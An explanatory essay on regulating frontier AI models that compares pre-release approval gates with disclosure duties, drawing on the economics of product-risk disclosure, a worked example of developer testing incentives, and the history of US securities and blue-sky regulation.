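# Approval Gates and Mandated Disclosure in the Regulation of Frontier AI Models

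## Approval gates, disclosure duties and the dispute over frontier models

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models know more about them than anyone else, because they run the tests and see the failures. They also choose when to release the models. A legislature that wants the government to learn of a dangerous model in time has two basic tools. It can forbid release until an official has reviewed the evidence and given approval, as the United States and Europe do with new medicines. Or it can let developers release models but require them to report what they know, roughly as the United States does with companies that sell shares to the public. Most laws and bills on advanced AI combine the two, and since 2023 lawmakers, developers and researchers have argued over how much to take from each.

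### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though each law draws the line differently. Unlike a narrow model, which does one job, a general-purpose model can write code, summarise research and answer questions about chemistry. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define frontier models by capability relative to other models. Their examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the duties they propose apply before anyone knows what the model can do. They also admitted that the definition was too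 loose for a statute, and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first stand-in.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause mass harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale or helping to build a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues add that access to the model must significantly raise the risk above what people could manage without it. A model that repeats weapon-making instructions already easy to find would not qualify. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on general-purpose models excludes some dangerous narrow systems, which they would leave to more targeted laws. One such system, designed for drug discovery, produced over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for poisons.

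An approval gate is a rule that forbids an activity until an authority has judged the evidence and given permission. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) treat testing and veto as inseparable parts of such a regime. The regulator requires the firm to test, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A rule that only restricts market entry or only requires tests does not qualify. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor rescinded, required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make them wait for permission to proceed.

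That order imposed a disclosure duty, which is a legal duty to report specified information, with no need for permission to proceed. The report may go to the public, or only to a regulator or an independent evaluator (a body outside the developer that tests models or checks safety claims). Reporting only to a regulator or evaluator is called confidential reporting.

### A scale of regimes

Between a developer's free choice and a full licence lie several intermediate arrangements.

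| Regime | What the developer does | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary statement | Publishes what it chooses | Ask for more |
| Public disclosure | Publishes specified information | Punish omissions and falsehoods |
| Confidential reporting | Sends specified information to a regulator or evaluator | Question, investigate, punish omissions |
| Notification with a waiting period | Reports, then holds the release for a fixed time | Examine the model during the wait |
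| Power to block | Reports, and may release unless the authority objects | Stop a release it finds dangerous |
| Full licence | Applies, and waits for a decision | Refuse, set conditions, withdraw permission later |

The biggest change, at the bottom of the table, is in what happens when the regulator does nothing. The developer can then release the model if the regulator only has a power to block, but not if release requires a licence. An understaffed regulator will therefore err towards release under a power to block and towards delay under a licence, whatever its officials think of the model.

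Real regimes often combine several of these arrangements:

- A new drug needs a full licence: the company tests the molecule on animals and then on people, files the results, and may not market the drug until the regulator approves.
- A US share offering joins public disclosure to a wait: the company files a detailed statement and may not complete sales until it takes effect, but federal officials do not judge whether the shares are a good buy.
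- SB 53, a California law of 2025, relies on public disclosure, with confidential reports to the state on some matters.
- The EU AI Act relies mainly on confidential reporting to the European Commission, which can restrict a model but does not approve it beforehand.
- The US review order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers notification with a wait of up to 30 days, and developers may decline.

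The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Yet the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill for full licensing would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. If they are right, American developers already face something close to an approval gate in practice, even though no statute requires it.

### Three tests

The first thing to assess in any of these regimes is information quality, meaning whether the regime gives someone who can act a true and complete account of what a model can do, early enough to act on it. This depends heavily on elicitation as well as honesty. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the most a model can do, so that a test does not understate it. A developer can report every result faithfully and still mislead if its testers gave up too soon. Anderljung and colleagues warn that shallow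 outside audits also risk misleading people, because they provide false assurance.

Regulation takes staff time, testing and waiting, for the regulator as well as the developer. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main expense in drug regulation is the experiments that precede the agency's decision, not the decision itself. A disclosure duty that required equally thorough tests could therefore cost nearly as much as an approval gate, apart from the waiting. A fixed set of tests also burdens a small company more than a large one, which is why Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers.

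The remaining test is how a regime fails. False approval means letting a dangerous product through, and false rejection means stopping or delaying a harmless one. Concealment occurs when a developer hides what it knows or deliberately avoids finding out. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Strictly speaking, only an authority with the power to decide can wrongly approve or reject a product, but disclosure has a counterpart to false approval. A developer can accurately report a danger and still release the model because nobody has the power to stop it.

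### From licences to disclosure and back

The demand for licences came partly from the industry. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts to audit the results. He intended these rules for future systems rather than the models of 2023.

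Two other witnesses took positions that have lasted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, favoured a review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which a developer must show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to make companies disclose their training data and their models' performance. She saw no need for a new agency, but conceded that some tools might need a licence when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her.

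Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, developed the idea in more detail that year. Their options range from voluntary disclosure, through mandatory reporting and fines, to requiring a licence to release, or even develop, a frontier model. They would reserve licences for activities where evidence points to large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. They cautioned that a licence could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

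In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a federal AI law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body as the first of the framework's five pillars. The regime would have covered more than frontier models. *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), from the law firm Akin Gump, describes a registration requirement for companies developing sophisticated models or models for use in high-risk situations. Congress did not enact the framework.

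The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already replied to the May hearing in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. Its two main objections to a new AI regulator are that dozens of existing agencies already have the expertise to judge particular uses of AI, and that established companies would help shape the rules and gain from raising their rivals' costs. The institute also opposes compulsory audits and impact assessments, arguing in part that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many assessments would be out of date before anyone finished them. It distrusts mandatory transparency too, because it says privacy notices and food labels barely change what consumers do. That evidence has limited force for frontier models, because a report on a model's ability to attack computer networks is useful if a regulator or security specialist reads it,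 even if consumers don't.

California's legislature then sought a middle ground between disclosure and licensing with SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, but no official would have had to approve a release. The attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also reports that developers would have needed the ability to turn off models under their control. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes bill text that imposed these duties before a developer first trained a model.

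Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the legislature, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its scope. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, an argument similar to the one Montgomery had made in Washington. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

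His point about size is fair, as the drug-discovery system shows, but it counts equally against a pure disclosure law that covers only large models, so it is no reason to prefer reports to permits. The bill's supporters thought waiting was riskier. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly.

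Newsom had asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise on what should come next. Their group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared in June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill, but its principle of "trust but verify" pointed towards disclosure with outside checks. The report found the industry systematically opaque about its sources of training data, its safety and security practices, its pre-release testing and the effects of its models after release. It therefore recommended that developers publish this information to clear standards.

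Other people would do the verifying. Outside evaluators would get legal protection for testing models, employees would get protection for reporting problems, and a reporting system would collect cases of harm after release. Bommasani and colleagues drew on the history of consumer products and energy, where they saw benefits in using an industry's expertise while checking its claims independently. They answered Newsom's call for a more empirical approach by counting simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. This left room for early action. California enacted SB 53 three months later.

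By mid-2026 review before release had returned, this time at the White House. The lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues trace the June executive order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit security flaws at scale (*New AI Executive Order*, 2026). In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a further set of voluntary commitments, which centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Proposals in Congress would go further. A Senate draft reported in September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) and three bills before Congress in December would all give the government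 power to block models.

### The main reason on each side

Supporters of a gate argue that punishment comes too late. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMa, a language model, and let researchers apply for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. No fine or recall order can retrieve a file that strangers have copied. The argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, and weaker where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can cut off access, although an attacker may need only a few days of access. A release gate would not stop someone from stealing a model before release, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues also consider licensing development.

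Supporters of disclosure reply that an approval is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. Bommasani and colleagues note the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that no robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed. A drug regulator can use established statistics to look for known kinds of harm, such as liver damage, but an official who had to approve a frontier model would have far less evidence to rely on. Publishing methods and results lets outsiders find mistakes and build better tests, which a later approval gate could use.

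Poor tests weaken both approval gates and disclosure duties, however. If a developer's tests miss a capability, its licence application and its public report will both omit it. An approval gate makes that mistake part of an official decision, which may reassure people who would otherwise have kept looking. With disclosure, the mistake can still be corrected if someone reads the report closely and the released model has not already caused harm.

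Events since 2023 have strengthened the case for an approval gate but have not settled it. Anderljung and colleagues said licensing should depend on whether there was evidence that models could cause large-scale harm and whether other rules were inadequate. The cyber capabilities that prompted the June order largely meet the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on what developers disclose when the law requires them to report but not to seek approval, and on whether anyone can act on those reports in time.

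## What each rule gives developers reason to test and to reveal

A developer can report only what it has found out, and it decides how hard to look. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s, mostly among sellers of ordinary goods. Their models help predict when a company will reveal bad news even when the law doesn't require it to, and when a legal duty to disclose gives it a reason to stop looking.

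### Why silence can count as bad news

An early result suggests that the law need not require disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted the apples. They can check any claim after the sale, so the seller cannot get away with a lie. But the seller can say nothing, or something vague such as "at least six".

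Buyers who hear "at least six" will conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, they will conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if it is low and nobody else sells apples. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year.

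Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, describe how voluntary disclosure can spread through a market, a process economists call unravelling. The firm with the best product discloses to stand out, the next best then has the same reason to disclose, and eventually only the worst stays silent. If this always worked, customers who knew that a developer had tested whether its model could help build a weapon would treat silence about the results as an admission that it could. A disclosure duty would then cost money and reveal nothing new.

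### Where the pressure to disclose fails

Unravelling works only if the audience knows that the seller has the information. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that otherwise sellers with bad news stay silent, and the audience can't tell them apart from sellers who have no news.

The apple example shows how much this protects a silent seller. Suppose that half of the sellers have never counted their apples, that buyers can't tell which half, and that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely. Buyers will then pay for a silent seller's box as if it held about 41 apples, and any seller who has counted fewer than 41 will keep quiet. If only one seller in ten has not counted, the figure falls to 24. The more the public knows about which tests a developer has run, the less the developer can gain by hiding the results. Even publishing a list of tests without results would give the developer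 some reason to say more.

Grossman's buyers also care about the answer because they will eat the apples. A frontier model can harm those who never bought it, such as a hospital that loses its computer network to an attacker who used the model. Most customers have little reason to pay less for a model that can break into networks, and a security firm might pay more. A developer therefore loses little by staying silent about such a capability unless investors, insurers or officials react to the silence.

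Dranove and Jin collect other reasons why sellers stay silent. Even cigarette makers with less harmful brands kept quiet about long-term harm, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. AI developers have a similar reason to stay silent if one company's bad result would make the public wary of every frontier model. A firm with good results today may also hold back because it fears having to publish worse ones later. And some buyers don't treat silence as a bad sign. In the model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, the incentive to disclose weakens if even a small fraction of buyers always assume that a product is safe.

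### How a disclosure duty can deter testing

Compulsory disclosure, the obvious remedy, can't make a firm reveal what it doesn't know, and it leaves the firm worse off if it finds bad results.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that do not know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out. Buyers bear the harm and can't see whether a firm has investigated. Firms publish good findings and hide bad ones unless they have a duty to disclose both. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes discover whether a firm is withholding findings.

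The duty to disclose makes testing less valuable to a firm for two reasons. First, the firm can no longer hide bad results. Second, a firm that has not tested does better than before, because buyers stop suspecting it of hiding something and assume its product carries only an average risk.

Polinsky and Shavell express this in terms of profit. Let π(h) be a firm's profit when buyers believe that its product will cause harm h. Under a duty to disclose, learning h is worth the average of π(h), minus π at the average h. Without a duty, let s be the level of harm that buyers infer from silence. Learning h is then worth the extra profit π(h) − π(s), averaged over all possible results, with any result worse than s counting as zero because the firm hides it. That value is always larger, so fewer firms will investigate under a duty. Some still will, because knowing the risk lets a firm set a better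 price, which keeps the value under a duty above zero.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Their case for voluntary disclosure is that more firms test their products, so more of them learn that their products are safe and say so. That is little help to a government that wants to learn about dangerous capabilities. Voluntary disclosure helps such a government only if developers fix what they find without reporting it. Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out this possibility because its firms decide how careful to be before they learn the risk.

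A duty to disclose test results can discourage sellers from testing even when tests are free, as Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) found in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all.

Less testing is not always a loss, though. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguishes information that lets someone raise a thing's value from information that only reveals its value in advance. In his model, sellers who may keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information, and he concludes that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. Tests for dangerous capabilities rarely provide only advance knowledge, because someone can use the results to fix the model or hold it back.

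Shavell's conclusion is also weaker when the seller starts out knowing more than the buyer. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that compulsory disclosure is then no longer ideal, and that voluntary disclosure can do better under some conditions. Frontier developers start out knowing more because they have seen the training data and tested earlier models, so they often suspect what a test will show before they run it.

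Harsher penalties for withholding information may not help either. In Dye (2017), *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a seller who withholds an estimate of an asset's value may have to pay damages to the buyer. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rises, probably because buyers pay more for an asset when they expect compensation if it disappoints. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price in this way.

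Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a government could solve this by requiring testing as well as disclosure. If it could perfectly control how much firms test, it should obviously make them disclose the results too. But the tests are hard to specify. US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test whether the cables last.

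### The burden of proof under an approval gate

Under a duty to disclose only what it knows, a developer that has learned nothing about its model can still release it, so ignorance protects the developer. An approval gate removes that protection, because the developer can't release the model without supplying evidence that persuades the official.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models how much evidence a firm will supply to get a product approved. The firm pays for research whose results arrive gradually and in public, and it earns the same from approval whether or not the product is safe. An evaluator, who pays nothing for the research, gains if a safe product reaches the market and loses if a harmful one does. If the evaluator's loss from a harmful product is 99 times its gain from a safe one, it breaks even on approval when it is 99% confident that the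 product is safe. The firm continues its research until the results meet the evaluator's standard or look so poor that further research isn't worth the money.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing control:

- **The firm controls the research and makes one take-it-or-leave-it request.** It stops as soon as the evaluator would barely say yes, at 99% in this example.
- **The evaluator can keep asking for more.** Because more evidence costs the evaluator only time, the standard rises. The firm faces a longer and more expensive path, so it gives up sooner when early results are bad.
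- **The evaluator fixes a standard in advance.** The best standard to fix is lower than the one that open-ended questioning would produce, because a reachable standard keeps the firm researching.

Regulators and developers both do better with a standard fixed in advance than with open-ended questioning. This is a strong reason for a regulator to announce what it will accept before developers begin testing.

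Whether the firm should control the research depends on the cost of research and the harm from delay. If both were zero, a fixed standard would produce full information and no mistakes, while control by the firm would let through too many harmful products. If either is high enough, control by the firm works better, because an evaluator who doesn't pay for the research demands too much of it, and firms abandon worthwhile products. Even then, the evaluator decides whether to approve the product, so the result supports limiting how much evidence an official demands, but not releasing products without approval.

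Testing a frontier model may cost little compared with the harm from a serious attack, which favours a demanding standard. But delay may cost the developer a great deal, since a model can lose its lead within months, and this favours a less demanding one. Henry and Ottaviani add the firm's profit to the evaluator's gains and losses, so a very profitable product strengthens the case for control by the firm. A legislature that gives more weight to mass harm than to profit would find that case weaker.

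Their model also assumes that nobody can hide an unfavourable result. Henry and Ottaviani note that private research would lead to the same outcome if the firm could prove its results and the evaluator could see how long the research had lasted. A developer that runs ten tests in private and submits the best one breaks the second condition. An approval gate therefore needs a record of every test the developer runs.

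A later paper, *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), compares approval with liability and with the power to withdraw a product after release. It concludes that approval, when used, should be lenient. That advice is hard to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because withdrawal would come too late.

### A worked example

Some invented figures can illustrate how each rule changes a developer's decision. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a perfect test costs the developer $5 million. If the test finds the capability, the developer can quietly fix the model and avoid $100 million in liability. If it has to publish the bad result, it loses $200 million in sales and investment. A clean result earns it nothing.

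If the developer has no duty to disclose what it knows, the test has a 10% chance of saving it $100 million, which is worth $10 million on average. The test costs $5 million, so the developer is $5 million better off on average. If the developer must disclose what it knows, a bad result saves it $100 million but costs it $200 million, for an average loss of $10 million, or $15 million including the price of the test.

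| Rule | Testing and obeying the rule | Not testing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Gains $5 million | No change | Tests, fixes the model and tells nobody |
| Duty to disclose what it knows | Loses $15 million | No change | Does not test |
| Duty to test and disclose | Loses $15 million | Pays the expected penalty | Tests only if the expected penalty exceeds $15 million |
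| Approval gate | Gains the value of permission, less $15 million | Cannot release | Tests if permission is worth more than $15 million |

A duty to disclose what the developer knows has the worst outcome in the table, because the public learns nothing and the developer doesn't fix the model. With no duty, the public still learns nothing, but the developer does fix the model.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the authorities catch three offenders in ten, the fine for not testing must exceed $50 million to outweigh the $15 million that testing costs the developer. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Permission to release a leading model is probably worth far more than $15 million, so an approval gate can give the developer reason to test without any fine.

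The developer could also test, fix the model and illegally hide the result. It then gains $5 million, less a 10% chance of the expected penalty for hiding. If that penalty is below $50 million, the developer profits from hiding. If it is higher, a developer with no duty to test won't test, so no level of penalty leads to disclosure. Above $200 million, the developer would rather publish a bad result than hide it, but it has no result to publish because it didn't test. A duty to test therefore needs two penalties, one for failing to test and a much larger one for hiding what the test found. A gate has the same problem, because a developer can knowingly submit a false clean report, although it then also risks losing its permission.

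If the developer reports to a regulator in confidence, a bad result might cost it $40 million instead of $200 million. With the other numbers unchanged, testing then gains it $1 million even under a duty to disclose only what it knows, so it tests. An expected penalty above $40 million is enough to deter it from hiding a bad result. Testing breaks even when reporting a bad result costs $50 million. Confidential reporting can therefore bring out information that a public duty would suppress, but the public doesn't see it.

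This depends on what the regulator does next. If it can block the release after a bad report, the developer could also lose the value of the release, and the cost of reporting may rise above $50 million again. A power to block can therefore discourage testing when the developer is allowed to release an untested model. A full licensing requirement avoids this because untested models don't get a licence.

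Requiring a developer to publish what it knows discourages testing most when a test is most likely to find a problem. If the developer privately puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 30%, testing would gain it $25 million without this duty but lose it $35 million with it.

Liability also affects whether developers test. Even with no duty at all, a developer would not test if a quiet fix saved it less than $50 million. A law that shields developers from lawsuits would therefore remove one of their reasons to test.

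### When the developer chooses the test

So far the only test available to the developer has been perfect. Suppose the developer can also choose a weak test that costs $1 million and finds a dangerous capability, when one is present, only one time in five. With the weak test, the chance of a bad result falls from 10% to 2%, and the average loss from having to test and publish falls from $15 million to $3 million.

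With no duty to publish, the developer would still choose the perfect test, because it gains $5 million from that test and only $1 million from the weak one. Once it has to publish the results, it prefers the weak test by $12 million. Even a serious test makes some errors, but here the developer profits from the weak test's errors. It will probably publish a clean result, which lowers the estimated chance that the model has a dangerous capability only from 10% to about 8%.

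An approval gate can prevent this if the official understands the test. An official who needs 99% confidence will not accept a result that leaves them at about 92%. If the official can't tell a weak test from a strong one, the developer will submit the weak one and get an approval that means very little. Under a disclosure duty, no one has to find the evidence good enough, so the law has to specify how strong the test must be.

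DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find a similar pattern in a model where sellers design their own tests. Sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests. Raising the standard for certification can give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests. A report that a frontier model "passed" is thus much less useful than one that describes how hard the testers tried to make it fail.

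### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a developer as a single decision-maker that cares about the money from one product. Grossman left out any continuing relationship between seller and buyer to make hiding information as tempting as possible. But frontier developers release new AI models every few months and need governments and large customers to believe their reports, so getting caught in a lie could hurt them much more than a fine. Concern for reputation is also part of why publishing a bad result costs $200 million in the example, so it gives developers more reason both to report honestly and to avoid testing.

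A company's staff also know what it has found, and some of them disclose it, which is why many proposals protect whistleblowers. Leaks make it riskier to hide a result. In the example, a developer with no duty to test could respond to that risk by not testing at all instead of testing secretly. Whistleblower protection therefore works better alongside a duty to test.

Rivals may do some of the testing. Plambeck and Taylor (2015) show in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* that firms have reason to test each other's products and expose violations, because the regulator may then block a competitor's sales. In their model, testing by the regulator displaces testing by competitors and can even reduce firms' efforts to comply. Relying on competitors works well in industries with a moderate number of firms, each with a strong brand and high quality, and this describes frontier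 AI fairly well. But rivals can usually test a model only after its release, and they may hesitate to publicise a danger that their own models share.

Finally, some developers have their own reasons to test. The firm in Henry and Ottaviani's model values research only as a way to win approval, but a real developer may care about safety or need the results to improve its product. Customers pay for models that write code and find software flaws, so developers have a commercial reason to measure those skills, but not to measure how well a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A duty to disclose what they know, without a duty to test, is therefore most likely to discourage tests for capabilities that customers don't pay for.

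## What securities regulation shows about disclosure duties

Since 1933, US federal law has required companies that offer shares to the public to make disclosures. Many US states also ran approval gates for the same offerings, and China replaced its approval gate with a disclosure system between 2019 and 2023. Economists can therefore compare the two approaches on a single product, which they can rarely do elsewhere.

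### How the American system works

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company selling new shares or bonds to the public to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement describes the company's business, finances, main risks and dealings with insiders, and includes independently audited accounts. SEC staff may comment on anything that looks missing or unclear, and companies normally wait until the staff have no more questions before they sell. The SEC can therefore delay an offering because the filing is incomplete, but it can't block one because the business is bad if the company has fully disclosed its condition.

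Much of the duty depends on whether a fact is material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two Supreme Court cases that define the term. Under *TSC v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would view it as important. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

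Under the 1933 Act, investors who lose money can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement. The company has almost no defence, even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can usually escape liability if they prove they investigated with reasonable care. Staying ignorant therefore doesn't protect any of them, whereas it would under a duty to disclose only what they knew.

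In a 1973 speech, *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, SEC commissioner A. A. Sommer described a planned Penn Central bond offering that collapsed after a lawyer for the banks behind it insisted on full disclosure. Sommer said this probably saved investors from putting millions more into a company that was about to fail.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended disclosure duties beyond the sale of securities. Companies listed on an exchange must file quarterly reports, annual reports with audited accounts, and current reports on Form 8-K after certain events.

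### Whether investors did better

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that any of this had helped. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared all the larger new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28, before the SEC existed, with those from 1949–55. He tracked their prices for five years as a percentage of the market average, so 100 means a share matched the market. The spread in the table is the standard deviation.

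| Years after issue | Average, 1923–28 | Average, 1949–55 | Spread, 1923–28 | Spread, 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

After one year, buyers in both periods were about 18% behind the market. The later issues did significantly better in the third and fourth years, but Stigler attributed this mainly to the shares issued in 1928, which made up a third of the earlier sample and were soon hit by the Great Depression.

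Stigler's figures contained errors. The legal scholar Joel Seligman recounts that Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them and found that the later issues did better in all five years. Stigler's own recalculation gave four years out of five, though some differences were too small to be statistically significant. Seligman adds that Stigler should have compared shares that were equally sensitive to market swings, and that he ignored dividends. The dividend objection is weak, because Stigler had checked a small sample and found that counting dividends would probably favour the 1920s. A Federal Trade Commission paper raises the more basic problem that earlier rules already required some companies to disclose before 1933, so Stigler was comparing two levels of disclosure rather than disclosure with none.

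Average returns are also a poor measure of whether disclosure warns buyers about risk. Buyers who know about a risk pay less for the share, so their average return need not change. But they should be surprised less often, and the spread of returns did fall sharply. Stigler thought this was because fewer young companies were selling shares. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 issues in his 1923–27 count, but only six of 26 in 1949–54, and he suspected that the SEC's rules had shut them out. Friend and Herman replied that investors had turned down risky issues once they could see the risk. If so, disclosure had worked like an approval gate, with buyers deciding which issues to reject.

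In *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information*, Simon (1989) later controlled for some of these differences, including whether a company had sold shares before and whether a third party had appraised the issue. She found that investors' forecast errors varied significantly less after the Act. Even before it, investors had formed sensible expectations in markets where information was easy to get. A disclosure duty probably adds most where outsiders can't easily find things out for themselves, as with a frontier model before release.

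George Benston similarly attacked the 1934 Act in 1973. He compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had already published their sales with companies that had not, and found no benefit to investors from forcing the second group to publish. He also found that share prices hardly moved when companies filed their annual reports. Sommer answered that the market already knew the earnings by then, because companies announce them weeks earlier. He argued that the filing still mattered because a company that must soon file the figures, and can be liable for them, has reason to announce them accurately.

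Sommer also argued that voluntary disclosure had been inadequate before 1934, because 38% of the companies on the exchange had not published their sales and 54% had not published their cost of goods sold. Friend and Randolph Westerfield found a flaw in Benston's comparison. All 193 companies that kept their sales secret had published their net income and a balance sheet, so they were a poor sample of secretive companies.

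Zhao, Li and Xu made a better comparison in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*. They scored New York-listed companies on the overall quality of their accounts before the Act, then compared the worst tenth with the best tenth from 1932 to 1936. The part of share price swings that general market factors don't explain fell by about 10% more among the worst disclosers, and their shares also became easier to trade. The effect on total price swings was smaller. The sample includes only shares listed both before and after the Act, so the result can't be due to regulation keeping risky newcomers out, which was Stigler's explanation. Binz and Graham, in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, also found that earnings announcements gave investors more information after the Act.

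The clearest evidence that investors valued disclosure comes from 1964, when Congress extended the 1934 Act's duties to large companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares these companies with listed ones that already had to disclose. Between the first proposal and the law taking effect, shares in the most affected companies rose 11.5% to 22.1% more than shares in similar listed companies. These shares also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of insiders, who lost a chance to profit from secrecy. Zhao and colleagues caution that results from this market may not carry over to the Acts of the 1930s.

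Disclosure may have helped shareholders partly by changing how managers behaved. Sommer said that securities lawyers often saw companies drop questionable deals with insiders rather than report them. A developer that must report its security failures may likewise fix them first. But a company always knows when it has made a deal with an insider, whereas a developer that fears publicity can avoid discovering failures by not testing.

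### Approval gates for shares

Kansas created the first American approval gate for securities in 1911. Its bank commissioner could permit a sale only if he judged that the security "promises a fair return", according to *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation* (Mahoney and Mei, 2025). Companies gave information to the commissioner rather than to investors. By the early 1930s every state except Nevada had a securities law, though not all these laws required approval.

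The first federal bills of 1933 copied this approach, which became known as merit review. Braisted explains in *State Registration of Securities* that Congress rejected it partly because lawmakers thought it unworkable and partly because approval would look like a federal endorsement of shares that were still risky. The states kept their own approval gates, and as late as 1997 the SEC counted about 40 states that conducted merit reviews, according to Campbell.

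Every interstate offering also had to meet the federal disclosure rules, so researchers could measure what a gate added to disclosure. *Minimum Quality Versus Disclosure Regulations* (Hilke 1987), a Federal Trade Commission staff study, examined share offerings from 1973, 1976 and 1979. It compared the later returns on offerings that strict states admitted with the returns on all the SEC-registered offerings in the sample. The admitted shares were slightly less risky, and the difference was statistically significant. Their returns were slightly lower, but that difference could have been chance.

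Strict states also unanimously admitted or excluded only a tiny proportion of the offerings. If the officials had been detecting a real difference in quality, their decisions should have overlapped much more. Hilke found a similar failure with mutual funds. Several strict states excluded funds that invested in oil exploration, gold mining and new technology companies. Their rules had not kept up with the economy of the 1970s, and many of the excluded funds did well.

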